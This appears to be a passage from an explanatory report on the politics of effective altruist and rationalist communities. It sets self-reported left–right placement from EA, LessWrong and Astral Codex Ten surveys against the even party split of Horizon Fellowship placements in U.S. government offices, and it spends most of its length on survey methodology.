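# The politics of AI safety communities and the party split of policy fellowship placements

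## What is being measured, and in whom?

Much of the early work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence came out of a few small communities, including effective altruists, who try to find and act on the most effective ways of helping others, and rationalists, who gather around the web forum LessWrong. A growing number of researchers and policy specialists, many of them from one or both of those communities, now work on AI safety professionally. As governments have begun to write rules for AI, people in Washington have begun to argue about the politics of these groups, and two kinds of figures come up in the argument. Community surveys ask members about their own views, and the answers lean clearly to the left. Policy fellowships, which place technical experts in government offices for a year or two, report how many fellows work for Republicans and how many for Democrats, and those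 counts are close to even.

The two results can both be true because they measure different facts about different sets of people. The survey records how respondents describe their own views, and the placement count records who employs the fellows.

### Three groups without a membership list

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) dates effective altruism (EA) to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Many adherents later came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity unless someone finds a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. A good number took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

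Effective altruism has no formal membership list. The closest thing is the list of people who have taken the giving pledge, and it is a poor substitute. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that analyses the movement's main questionnaire, used the pledge to estimate the movement's size in *EA Survey 2019*. About 4,400 people had taken the pledge, and 843 of them, or 19%, had answered the previous year's survey. If 19% of all effective altruists had answered, there would be around 13,000 of them. Rethink Priorities distrusted this estimate because many people who take the pledge have no other contact with the movement and may not identify with it. Other estimates were much lower. One put the number who attend several events a year, write online or work for an EA organisation at 500 to 2,000. Local group organisers reported a total of 2,124 regular attendees.

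Estimates of the size of the effective altruism (EA) community depend mostly on who is counted. Rethink Priorities uses a five-level scale of engagement, from people who have only heard of effective altruism to people who help lead a group or work at an EA organisation. It estimated that about 2,300 people were in the top two levels. Adding the middle level brought the estimate to about 6,500, with a 90% interval of roughly 4,700 to 10,000. The middle level is permissive and includes anyone who has followed several articles, podcasts or events and sometimes considers the movement's principles when choosing a career or a charity. These estimates are now old. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs programmes for the community, also counts people by tier of engagement. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports growth of 20–25% in every tier during 2025, after two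 years of moderate decline.

The rationalist community is an even looser group, made up of the readers and writers around LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex. A person can read both for years without giving a name. Alexander started a regular survey of LessWrong, which others have since continued. *The LessWrong Community Census*, the forum's index to these surveys, says they are meant to provide data to learn from and argue about, and to find out more about the users. Despite its name, the census is a voluntary questionnaire open to anyone who wants to fill it in.

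People who work on AI safety have employers, so their jobs can be counted. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* adds up staff by organisation and counts 489 full-time-equivalent workers at 45 organisations in non-technical AI safety, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. It also reports that more than 300 researchers now have an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022, though some of them may have added the tag to describe work they already did because it had become fashionable. A headcount by employer doesn't give pollsters a list of people to sample.

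*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) have merged into one broader "AI safety epistemic community". Web forums, careers advice and forecasting help hold it together. This claim is about shared ideas and institutions, and does not establish how many people belong to more than one of the three groups. The same person may well answer an EA survey and a LessWrong census within a few months.

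People also change what they call themselves. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. This is one writer's impression, but if it is right, surveys of effective altruists will lose these people even if their politics stay the same.

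### Policy fellowships, and why anyone counts their placements

A policy fellowship funds or arranges a fixed-term post for an expert in a government office or a think tank. Such posts are common in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists nearly a hundred fellowship and internship programmes, from sponsors including the American Veterinary Medical Association, the American Mathematical Society and the US Army. A few sponsors of fellowships are openly political, including the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center and American Moment, a conservative group. Congress welcomes outside technology experts partly because it has few of its own. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames this shortage on the loss of Congress's in-house technology think tank in 1995, under Newt Gingrich, and wants it rebuilt.

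The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the Horizon Fellowship, the programme at the centre of the argument about AI. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the terms for the next cohort. Horizon places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies at federal agencies, congressional offices and committees, and think tanks for up to two years. It pays their salaries, from $78,000 for junior fellows to $190,000 or more for senior ones, and the host organisation supervises and directs their work.

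Horizon recruits from the communities described above, for example by advertising its fellowship on LessWrong in *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*. It also recruits elsewhere, as a notice from Binghamton's careers service shows. The surveyed communities are therefore linked to the fellowships, but the advertising doesn't show how many fellows would call themselves rationalists or effective altruists.

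Supporters of AI legislation care about party balance because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and one party rarely holds that many seats. The parties have worked together on controlling exports of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that the offices of Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, drafted letters together about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China while Banks's office was hosting a Horizon fellow. Banks later introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying top-end chips, and his office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had played a part in it.

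Critics see this as a form of outside influence. The Washington Examiner points out that Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, which funds many EA projects, and that many effective altruists favor export controls. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum", and that their hosts decide what they work on. It also says it does not screen applicants for ideology.

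The suspicion comes from both sides. By September 2026 the Trump administration had made effective altruism a target, and Forlini quotes a Department of War post that reads "Americanism, not effective altruism". She reports that some people fear such attacks will break up the emerging common ground on AI rules. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, has accused the movement of retaining Republican-connected lobbyists as cover. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* quotes the group describing the method as "hire enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship". That charge concerns lobbyists, not fellows, but anyone who believes it is unlikely to be reassured by an even party split among host offices. The movement's left-leaning membership has evidently not earned it much trust on the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*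 that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement because it justified hoarding wealth.

### Four things that pass for a political leaning

When people argue about whether a group "leans left" or is "balanced", they may mean any of four things: where its members place themselves on a left-right scale, which political label they choose, which party they belong to or lean towards, or which party runs the office where they work. These often go together, but they can differ widely.

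Suppose Nora is an engineer who knows a lot about computer chips. She wants lower taxes and lighter regulation of business, but also legal abortion and easier immigration. On a left-right scale she marks the center, which is roughly the average of her views. If a questionnaire has a box for "libertarian", she ticks that instead, because it describes her better than any point on the scale. She tells a pollster that she leans Democratic, because abortion decides her vote. Then she wins a fellowship and goes to work for a Republican senator, whose office needs someone who understands export controls.

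A survey with only a left–right scale would count Nora as a centrist. A party poll would count her as a Democrat, and her fellowship would report a placement in a Republican office. The EA Survey would count her as neither left-leaning nor right-leaning, because she would answer "libertarian", which it lists separately from the left–right positions. All of these entries are correct. Errors arise only when someone reads one as another, for example by taking Nora's placement in a Republican office as evidence that she is a Republican.

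The party of the host office is a fact about Nora's employer, whereas her position, label and party are facts about her that can be learned only by asking her or watching what she does in politics. The office's party can change when she changes jobs or the senator loses an election, even if her views stay the same.

Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026), in *A political spectrograph*, note that party identity and liberal–conservative identification among Americans are more closely aligned than at any time in recent history. For a random American, you can therefore make a decent guess at one from the other. That guess is less reliable for a group with many libertarians, and it means little for members who live abroad and have no American party to lean towards.

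### What a place on the scale tells

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether ordinary people mean much when they place themselves on a liberal–conservative scale. In 1964 Philip Converse concluded from interviews with the American public that most people did not organise their opinions along liberal–conservative lines. Some later scholars have updated his work and still agree with him. Others, including the psychologist John Jost, think left–right outlooks show up in most people's public and private lives.

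Sabin-Miller and colleagues surveyed 508 Americans, recruited online to match the country in age, gender, race and party. Participants placed themselves on a slider from −50 (liberal) to 50 (conservative), both in general and on each of thirteen issues. They also rated their agreement with ten policy statements. Their general self-placement was steady, moving by about 5 points on average on the 100-point scale when they repeated it at the end of the survey. It was also close to the average of their placements on single issues.

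The match with actual policy positions was looser. Self-placement accounted for about 61% of the variation in people's average policy scores, and the line that best fitted the data was

policy score = 0.52 × self-placement − 8.

On this line, someone who marks "very conservative" (32) would have a policy score of about 9, only a little to the right of neutral. Someone who marks "very liberal" (−32) would score about −25, and someone at the center would score −8. So people tend to be more moderate on policy than their self-description suggests, and the gap is larger on the right. The exact numbers are only a rough guide, because the policy score measures how strongly people agree with statements, which is not quite the same unit as how conservative they feel, and ten different statements might have given a different line.

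On global trade and the regulation of companies, participants across the political spectrum tended to agree with the liberal position. Yet when liberals and conservatives had to place themselves on those issues, each group chose its own side. On abortion, wealth inequality and several other issues, liberals held similar views while conservatives' views varied widely, so "left" is a better guide to someone's views on those issues than "right" is.

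Sabin-Miller and colleagues conclude that most people use the liberal–conservative scale as a language, learned from political elites, into which they can translate opinions they may have formed without it. Participants also largely agreed on how liberal or conservative a political statement was, regardless of who was said to have made it. This reading seems sensible, and it suggests treating self-placement as a sound report of which side people think they are on and a rougher guide to what they want done. Self-placement may be a somewhat better guide for effective altruists and rationalists than for the general public, since even scholars in Converse's camp accept that politically sophisticated people hold views that fit the scale. The study did not test this in either community.

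The study is also American, and political labels mean different things in different countries. In the United States "liberal" means left of center, but in Australia the Liberal Party is the main center-right party, and in much of continental Europe a liberal is primarily someone who favors free markets. "Left" and "right" vary less in meaning, but people still judge them against the politics of their own country. A British Conservative can defend a tax-funded health service that is free to patients, a position held in America by the left of the Democratic Party. Effective altruism began in Oxford and has members in many countries, so two people who want the same policies may describe their politics differently. Reading "center left" as "Democrat" therefore assumes something the respondent didn't say.

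## What do the effective altruism surveys show?

The EA Survey is the main source of figures on the politics of effective altruists. Its latest round opened in December 2024 and drew 2,078 respondents. Of those who stated a position, 70% were left-leaning, 4.5% were right-leaning, 11.9% chose the center and 7.3% chose "libertarian". In earlier rounds, between 69% and 77% were left-leaning and around 3% were right-leaning.

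### How the survey works

Volunteers from two small groups, .impact and Charity Science, ran the first survey in May 2014. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, published by .impact, reports on a second round from November 2015. The group later renamed itself Rethink Charity. Rethink Priorities, which began by analysing the data, now runs the survey. The movement's forum indexes the results in *Effective Altruism Survey*, which describes the survey as annual, although there was no full round in 2016, 2021 or 2023.

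The effective altruism surveys are open to anyone who comes across an invitation, and nobody knows how closely this opt-in sample matches the movement as a whole. In 2014 the organisers posted the link on LessWrong and in effective altruist Facebook groups, sent it to mailing lists and wrote to people they knew. They also asked GiveWell, which recommends charities, and the Centre for Effective Altruism to share it, but neither did. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, attributes this partly to the organisers' own poor planning. By 2018 the survey had more help. *EA Survey 2018 Series*, by Whetstone and Hurford, thanks the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers advisers 80,000 Hours, Animal Charity Evaluators, a London group and Scott Alexander, who publicised the survey to his blog's readers.

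The analysts then remove people who do not accept the effective altruist label, including AI safety workers who have given it up. In 2019 respondents had to say that they broadly subscribed to the basic ideas of effective altruism, could "however loosely" be described as effective altruists, and had answered sincerely. About 360 people said no to one of the first two questions. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* kept 2,513 of 2,987 responses.

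The politics question offers a five-point scale (left, center left, center, center right and right), along with "libertarian", "other" and "prefer not to answer". Every round has included it except 2020, when Rethink Priorities dropped it to save space. The 2014 report has no political figures, and the 2015 report left them out although the team had collected them. Rethink Priorities has kept the question largely unchanged so that it can compare years, but it agrees with readers who would like more detail than a single scale provides.

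### The figures since 2017

The table gives the left-leaning share in two ways because the original reports did not all calculate it the same way. The other columns cover only people who stated a position, including those who chose "other".

| Year | Respondents | Left-leaning, of all respondents | Left-leaning, of those stating a position | Center | Libertarian | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
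| 2017 | 1,837 | 37% | 69% | 9% | 9% | 3.5% |
| 2018 | 2,607 | 61% | 71% | not given | not given | about 3% |
| 2019 | 2,513 | not given | 72% | not given | not given | just over 3% |
| 2022 | 3,567 | 63.6% | 76.6% | about 8% | about 6% | 2.9% |
| 2024 | 2,078 | not given | 70% | 11.9% | 7.3% | 4.5% |

Gertsch and Barnett (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, reported 64.8% on the left, 8.1% in the center, 8.7% libertarian and 3.3% on the right. The table's figures are slightly higher because they exclude the 6% who chose "prefer not to answer". The center and libertarian shares for 2022 come from the roughly nine in ten respondents whom Rethink Priorities could trace from one round to the next. The left-leaning and right-leaning shares in that group differed from those in the full sample by less than a percentage point.

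On the comparable figures, the left-leaning share rose slowly from 2017 to 2019, peaked in 2022 and then fell to about its 2018 level. One reader of the 2024 results commented that the 2022 figure was above the earlier trend and might be largely noise. That seems plausible, and it is a reason not to read too much into the fall since then.

The left-leaning group also shifted toward the center. In 2022, 36.8% of respondents were on the left and 39.8% on the center left. By 2024 the share answering "left" had fallen by more than a quarter, while the center-left share had continued a rise that began about a decade earlier. The libertarian share is smaller than in the earliest surveys but has changed little in recent years.

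The right-leaning group has always been very small. Only nine people answered "right" in 2018, too few for Rethink Priorities to assess how welcoming they found the movement. There were enough libertarians to analyse, and fewer than 1% of them called the movement very unwelcoming.

The lean appears in several cities. In 2017 Gertsch and Barnett compared respondents on the left with those who chose the center, the right or "libertarian". The left made up 83% of this group in the San Francisco Bay Area (which has a reputation for libertarians), 81% in London, 77% in Oxford, 74% in Boston and 64% in New York. Each city had few respondents, and the differences between cities were not statistically significant.

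The forum's index lists no political results from any survey after 2024, and its most recent entry, from December 2025, still uses the 2024 data. The latest political figures therefore predate the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism. Rethink Priorities had planned a shorter supplementary survey for 2025 and the next full survey for 2026, and had said it might include more detailed political questions in the supplement if there was room.

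### Why 2022 has two left-leaning shares

Sleegers and Moss (2023), in *EA Survey 2022*, first published graphs in which the left-leaning share was 63.6% in one place and 76.6% in another, and a puzzled reader asked which was right. Both were. The lower figure is a share of all 3,567 respondents, including those who gave no political answer. The higher one is a share of those who did:

63.6% ÷ 76.6% ≈ 83%.

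About 83% of respondents stated a position. Sleegers and Moss then changed the graphs to include only people who had answered.

The higher figure is the better guide to respondents' politics. With the lower figure, 63.6% left-leaning, nearly half of the remaining 36.4% gave no answer, so readers are likely to overestimate how many identified as centrists, libertarians or conservatives. Counting the non-answers lowers the left and right shares in the same proportion, so either way there were about 26 left-leaning respondents for each right-leaning one. The gap was wider still among Americans.

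Mixing the two methods can create a false trend. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* put 61% of respondents on the left, counting those who had not answered. The next year's report gave 72%, but most of the apparent rise came from the change in method. In a footnote to that report, Rethink Charity recalculates the 2018 figure as 71%. The difference is larger for 2017, when 785 people left the question blank. If they are counted, only 37% of respondents were left-leaning. Many of them probably never saw the question. A member of the survey team explained that 554 people had filled in a short questionnaire about donations, which omitted the question on race and presumably the one on politics too.

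Sleegers and Moss saw no sign that respondents avoided the politics question in 2022, since about as many answered it as answered others at a similar point in the survey. Of the 3,199 people in the traceable group, 187 gave up before reaching the question and 87 saw it and left it blank, which suggests little beyond the usual fatigue. Another 197 chose "prefer not to answer", a large number compared with the 79 people in the group who said they were right-leaning. If all 197 were on the right, the right-leaning share would rise from 2.9% to 9.4%, and the left-leaning share would fall to 72%. The true effect is almost certainly much smaller, as people of any politics may object to the categories or want privacy. Nonresponse could plausibly have hidden a good part of the right-leaning group, but not enough people to make the membership balanced.

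### The same people in 2022 and 2024

The 2024 survey had about 42% fewer respondents than the one before, which makes the change in percentages hard to interpret. For instance, the center-left share rose even though the number of center-left respondents fell by about 300. One reader suggested that leftists had quit the movement over its recent scandals. The best known of these was the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors.

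To test this idea, the survey team looked for people who had answered both rounds. About nine in ten respondents log in or leave an email address, so the team could check who had come back and whether they had changed their answers.

| Answer in 2022 | Traceable people | Missing in 2024 | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,013 | 785 | 77% |
| Center left | about 1,080 | 788 | 73% |
| Center | 210 | 155 | 74% |
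| Center right | 61 | 52 | 85% |
| Right | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Libertarian | 152 | 109 | 72% |

Most people in every group are missing. Some will have left the movement, but others didn't fill in the survey that year or used a different email address, so the important comparison is between the shares missing from each group.

The surveys give little support to the theory of a leftist exodus. People on the left were only slightly more likely not to return than those on the center left. Left-leaning people made up 77% of the traceable respondents who had stated a position in 2022, and 77% of those who returned.

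Some returning respondents did change their answers. Of the 228 who had answered "left" in 2022 and gave a political answer again, 154 repeated it and 61 moved to the center left. Of the 292 who had been on the center left, only seven moved to the left, while 32 moved to the center. Just one centrist moved to the center left. If people near a boundary had been choosing between the two answers at random, the numbers moving in each direction should have been closer to equal.

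These switches are large enough to explain the fall in the left-leaning share. Among returning respondents who had started on the left, center left or center, the number of left-leaning people dropped from 520 to 470. That drop equals about 7% of all returning respondents who had stated a position in 2022, while the left-leaning share of the whole sample fell by 6.6 percentage points. The 7% figure may slightly overstate the net shift, because the team did not publish the 2024 answers of people who had been libertarians or "other" in 2022, and some of them may have moved left.

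Gertsch and Barnett reported that 27% of people on the left in 2015 had moved to the center left by 2017, almost the same rate as in 2022–2024, and that 46% of centrists had also moved to the center left. This evidence is weak because they gave no counts, and 6 people out of 13 would produce a figure like 46.15%. Still, it raises the possibility that people routinely drift from the left to the center left as they get older, and that new left-wing recruits usually replace them.

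### How the right-leaning share could rise

Right-of-center respondents dropped out of the survey more often than any other group, with 67 of 79 absent in 2024, yet the right-of-center share of the sample rose from 2.9% to 4.5%.

The right-leaning share rose partly because fewer other people responded. The 2022 percentages imply about 86 right-leaning respondents and 2,270 left-leaning ones. The number who answered the politics question in 2024 is not public, but 1,866 people answered the question on race. If about as many answered on politics, there were 84 right-leaning respondents that year and 1,310 left-leaning ones. On that assumption, the number of right-leaning respondents barely changed, while the number of left-leaning respondents fell by more than 40%.

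The right-leaning respondents in 2024 were also mostly different people from those in 2022. Twelve right-leaning respondents from 2022 answered again in 2024, and most gave the same answer. The published data on switches add six more, who moved to the center right from the left, center left or center. That makes about 18 of the 84 right-leaning respondents in 2024. A few libertarians and people who gave no answer in 2022 may also have moved right, but unless a great many did, most of the 84 had no matching answer from 2022.

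Some of these respondents may have been new to effective altruism, which would mean that the movement had begun to recruit a little better on the right. Others may have been members for years but skipped the 2022 survey or taken it anonymously. The publicity in 2024 may also have reached a slightly different audience. The tracking data cannot separate these explanations.

The survey evidence also cannot show that the movement drives conservatives away. The survey team called the evidence on this weak, but added that it could think of few innocent reasons for one political group to become less likely to respond or to leave an email address. The evidence is indeed weak. Sixty-seven right-of-center respondents went missing, only about ten more than if they had gone missing at the same rate as the center left. Chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in fifty. People on the left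 went missing more often than the center left, and measured against their rate, the difference is only about six people, well within what chance could produce.

### Engagement and concern about AI

Effective altruists who are deeply involved or who worry most about AI matter more to the debate about policy fellowships than the average effective altruist does. In the 2024 survey, 12.8% of highly engaged respondents were pursuing careers in government and policy, compared with 7.2% of the rest. The published results do not break politics down by engagement. Rethink Priorities compared levels of engagement in 2019 by gender, age, race and income, but not by politics.

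In 2017 Gertsch and Barnett compared the priorities of people on the left with those of people who were in the center, on the right or libertarian. AI was rated a top or near-top cause by 42% of the 682 people on the left and 47% of the 212 others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. By the same figures, about 74% of those who gave AI high priority were on the left, compared with 76% of the two groups combined.

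Other causes divided the two groups far more. Environmentalism was a high priority for 42% of the left and 21% of the others, and animal welfare for 41% and 28%. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in the 2019 data. After allowing for other characteristics, the odds of giving climate change a higher priority were 2.8 times lower for people who were not left-leaning. Politics was not a strong predictor of concern about AI, unlike membership of LessWrong, which was associated with 2.5 times the odds of rating AI as a top priority. The models explained only a small part of the variation in people's priorities.

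Concern about AI has since spread through most of the movement. In the 2024 survey, about 70% of respondents rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, which limits how much this group's politics can differ from those of respondents as a whole. Even if everyone who gave AI a lower priority were left-leaning, the left would still make up about 57% of the high-priority group. Right-leaning respondents would make up only about 6% of that group even if all of them were in it.

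## What do the surveys of rationalists show?

Rationalists lean left, as effective altruists do, but a much larger share of them are libertarians. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 36% of respondents called themselves liberals, 27.5% libertarians, 18% social democrats and 5% conservatives. In the EA Survey that opened the same month, 7.3% were libertarians. Scott Alexander's 2024 survey of Astral Codex Ten (ACX) readers was about twenty times the size of the census, and nearly 70% of its respondents placed themselves on the left half of a left–right scale. About 30% were on the right half, far more than in the EA Survey, but the design of the scale accounts for some of the difference.

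### The LessWrong census

The main politics question in the census asks respondents to choose the label that fits them best, rather than place themselves on a left-right scale. In the early censuses, about 3% chose "conservative". The number of respondents grew from 166 in 2009 to 3,083 in 2016, then fell to 61 in 2020. The pseudonymous Screwtape, who also coordinates meetups for ACX readers, has run the census since the 2022 edition.

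| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 186 | 558 | 279 |
| Answered the politics question | 165 | 493 | 258 |
| Liberal | 27.3% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Libertarian | 33.9% | 25.2% | 27.5% |
| Social democrat | 16.4% | 22.3% | 17.8% |
| Socialist | 6.7% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Green | 1.2% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Conservative | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Reactionary | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| All other answers | 10.9% | 7.7% | 4.7% |

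The conservative share for 2022 comes from the count of three people in *2022 Survey Results*, which doesn't match the 1.2% printed beside it.

The large rise in conservatives in 2024 involves very few people. Thirteen respondents chose the label that year, compared with ten in 2023 from a sample about twice as large. At the 2023 rate, five would have chosen it in 2024. Chance would produce a jump that big about one time in thirty, but this is weaker evidence of a real change than it sounds, because any of the eleven labels on the list could have jumped. The combined share of conservatives, reactionaries and Christian democrats is steadier, at 4.8% in 2022, 3.9% in 2023 and 6.2% in 2024.

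Turnout halved in 2024, which Screwtape attributed largely to doing less publicity in a busy December. About 52% of respondents had taken an earlier census, compared with 31% in 2023, so some of the change in results between the two years may come from having fewer newcomers.

Another census opened on 7 December 2025 and closed about a month later. Screwtape planned to publish an analysis in late January, but as of June 2026 *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of survey posts, listed no results. Any results may not add much on politics. In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025), Screwtape was inclined to cut most of the politics questions, saying that someone might be curious about the subject "but that person isn't me".

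### How the list of labels affects the answer

The largest group changed from libertarians in 2022 to liberals in 2023, which Screwtape attributed to a change in the form. In 2022, people who disliked the listed labels could write in their own, and Screwtape suspected that this had drawn responses away from the main options. The 2023 census moved write-ins to a separate question.

There were too few write-in answers to support this explanation. Only 10 of the 165 people who answered in 2022 used the write-in option, and libertarians outnumbered liberals by 11. If all ten had chosen "liberal" instead, libertarians would still have led by one. It is also unlikely that all ten would have done so, since several wrote some version of "none" and one wrote "moderate".

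Chance and a change in who responded are better explanations. Even if the two labels had been equally popular in 2022, chance alone would have put one of them ahead by 11 or more about one time in three. The 2023 census also had three times as many respondents, because Screwtape had it advertised in a series of places to see which worked best. About one in six respondents came from the chat service Discord.

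A bigger effect comes from how finely the list divides each side. Someone left of center can choose between liberal, social democrat, socialist, green and several smaller labels, while a libertarian has one obvious choice. This makes it easier for libertarians to come first. Even in 2022, when libertarian was the most popular answer, 56 people chose it, compared with 85 who chose one of those four left-of-center labels. Reporting only the most popular answer that year would have made the community look libertarian, although about half of its members had chosen a label from the left.

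The list also has no centrist option. When asked in the 2023 census to describe their politics in their own words, 17 people wrote "centrist", more than the 10 who had chosen "conservative" from the list. Centrists who answer the main question must pick another label, and "liberal" is a natural choice. Other respondents may use "liberal" in its European, free-market sense. Only about half of respondents live in the United States, and "classical liberal" was among the common write-in answers in 2024. Some of the census's liberals are therefore probably closer to its libertarians than to American Democrats.

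An informal poll on LessWrong shows how much the labels "liberal" and "libertarian" can overlap. The most popular category, with 37 votes, combined left-libertarians, moderate liberals outside the United States and "liberaltarians". On a survey with fewer, broader categories, many of these 37 people could have called themselves either liberal or libertarian. Another 33 chose a category for American liberals, progressives and social democrats. Only 11 wanted a minimal state or none at all, which is what many outsiders take "libertarian" to mean.

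Small changes in wording can also matter. Earlier versions of the census explained the labels with examples, but the 2020 version dropped the examples and used a somewhat longer list. Alexander's survey once used Singapore to illustrate "neoreactionary", a label for people who reject modern democracy. Someone who admired Singapore's government but had no objection to elections might have ticked it. Alexander reworded the option in 2022, which probably made the answers more accurate but harder to compare with earlier years. One reader of a draft census complained that "libertarian" was listed first for no clear reason. People filling in a form sometimes favor the first acceptable option, although nobody seems to have tested whether that happened here.

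### What the libertarians and liberals want

The 2022 census asked about specific issues on 1-to-5 scales, and the answers help explain why both labels are popular. The average was 4.2 on abortion, where 5 was the most pro-choice position, and 4.1 on immigration, where 5 meant open or nearly open borders. On average, respondents leaned slightly toward lower taxes (2.7) and a lower minimum wage (2.8). Basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, averaged 3.7, so these respondents were not uniformly against government spending.

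This is roughly the profile of Nora, the imaginary engineer. Like her, most respondents who belonged to an American party were Democrats. *2022 Survey Results* gives two conflicting tallies of party membership. Both have 36 Democrats, but one has two Republicans and the other has seven. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by at least five to one in both, although "libertarian" was the most common label in the census. The tally that lists the Libertarian Party separately shows one member of that party.

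Survey answers from 2024 suggest that libertarians and left-liberals get along fairly well. When Screwtape asked which political identity people found hardest to empathise with, only 2% named libertarians, 3% liberals and 1% social democrats, compared with 22% each for communists and reactionaries and 10% for conservatives. About 61% wanted power to be more dispersed, a preference that libertarians and left-liberals could share, and 8% wanted it to be more centralised.

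### Have rationalists moved to the right?

Some rationalists think their community has drifted rightward. They cite more links to right-wing writers such as Richard Hanania, more distrust of government, and growing interest in raising birth rates, which they fear could reopen arguments about abortion and gay rights. Others reply that a decade ago LessWrong already had many libertarians and its members were already discussing neoreactionary writers.

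The census can't settle this. The libertarian share fell from 33.9% in 2022 to 25.2% in 2023, then rose to 27.5%. Chance would produce a fall that large about one time in thirty, and the change in recruitment could easily have contributed. Chance could easily explain the later rise. Comparisons with the early censuses are even less reliable, because the list of labels and the number of respondents have changed so much.

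Small samples can obscure even a fairly large shift. One member of the forum suggested that the right-wing share might have risen from 15% to 20% over ten years. In a random sample the size of the 2024 census, a true share of 20% would typically produce a result between 15% and 25%, so the census could miss a real five-point change or show one that hadn't happened. The best evidence against a large shift is that right-wing labels have stayed rare. About 3% of respondents chose "conservative" in the early years, and between 2% and 5% have done so since 2022.

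The share of respondents on the right depends on whether libertarians count, which people disagree about. In 2024 it was about a third with libertarians included and about 6% without them. That difference is larger than any plausible drift since the early censuses.

### The readers of Astral Codex Ten

Alexander's survey has a much bigger audience than LessWrong's. It drew 649 people in 2014 and a record 8,171 in 2019. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) reports 5,981 respondents, and the 2025 survey had 5,975. Subscribers get the invitation by email, which probably explains much of the difference in turnout. In Astral Codex Ten's *Take the 2025 ACX Survey*, Alexander told readers that it would take 20 to 30 minutes and offered free subscriptions to five randomly chosen respondents. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists no new survey between January and mid-April 2026.

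About 5,500 people in each of the last two surveys agreed to let Alexander publish their individual answers. Before releasing the data, he removed some political questions that might get people into trouble. Outsiders can therefore see the overall results but can't compare every political answer with a person's other answers.

Readers who take the survey place themselves on a left–right scale from 1 to 10 and, in a separate question, give a political label. In 2024 the most common labels were liberal, social democratic and libertarian, in that order. Readers also report whether they identify as rationalists or as effective altruists, so these groups' answers to the same questions can be compared.

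Readers who identified with LessWrong were a little further left than readers overall. Fewer were conservative, neoreactionary or alt-right, and more were liberal or libertarian. Effective altruists were further left still, with 16.4% on the right half of the scale compared with about 30% of all readers. Almost half of the effective altruists called themselves liberal, 30.5% social democratic, 15.3% libertarian and 4% conservative. Three chose "alt-right" and five chose "neoreactionary", so few that some may have been joking or clicked the wrong box.

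Much of the blog's right-wing readership thus seems to be less attached to the communities around it. In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, Screwtape treats either the blog's readers or LessWrong's users as reasonably approximating the rationalist community. But in the 2025 survey, 13% of readers said they were rationalists, 44% said "sorta" and 44% said no. Using the whole readership to represent rationalists would overstate the share of conservatives and understate the share of libertarians.

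Readers on the right half of the scale don't necessarily support Donald Trump. Only 4.3% of all readers viewed him favorably in 2024, so even if all of them were on the right half, they would make up about one in seven of that half. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) puts the figure at 7.4% after he won the election. With almost 6,000 respondents each year, that rise is too large to be chance, though somewhat different readers may have answered the second time. The survey closed in early January 2025, before Trump returned to office, so it doesn't measure reactions to his second term.

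A small group of frequent commenters can make the blog's readership look much more conservative than it is. Alexander wrote that commenters on posts about crime seemed to demand ever tougher punishments, and he was surprised when the survey showed that most readers disagreed. About 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times.

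### Why 16.4% in one survey and 2.9% in another?

The lower figure is the right-leaning share in the 2022 EA Survey, the most recent one available when Alexander published his 2024 results. The higher figure is the share of his effective altruist readers on the right half of the scale. Either the blog attracts effective altruists who are further right than average, or the two questions classify similar people differently.

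Alexander's scale, unlike the EA Survey's, has no center option and no separate boxes for "libertarian" and "other". It runs from 1 to 10, so the midpoint is 5.5, and a centrist has to pick 5 and count as left or pick 6 and count as right. When a reader complained about this in the comments at Astral Codex Ten, another replied that psychologists often leave out the midpoint because people otherwise cluster there. A third warned that many people wrongly take 5 to be the middle. That mistake would move centrists to the left half and make the readership look more left-wing than it is.

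A rough calculation shows how much the scale could matter. Suppose the 2022 EA Survey had used Alexander's scale, and its centrists, libertarians and people who answered "other" had split evenly between the two halves. Those groups made up about 8%, 6% and 6.5% of the people who stated a position, so the share on the right half would have been

2.9% + ½ × (8% + 6% + 6.5%) ≈ 13%.

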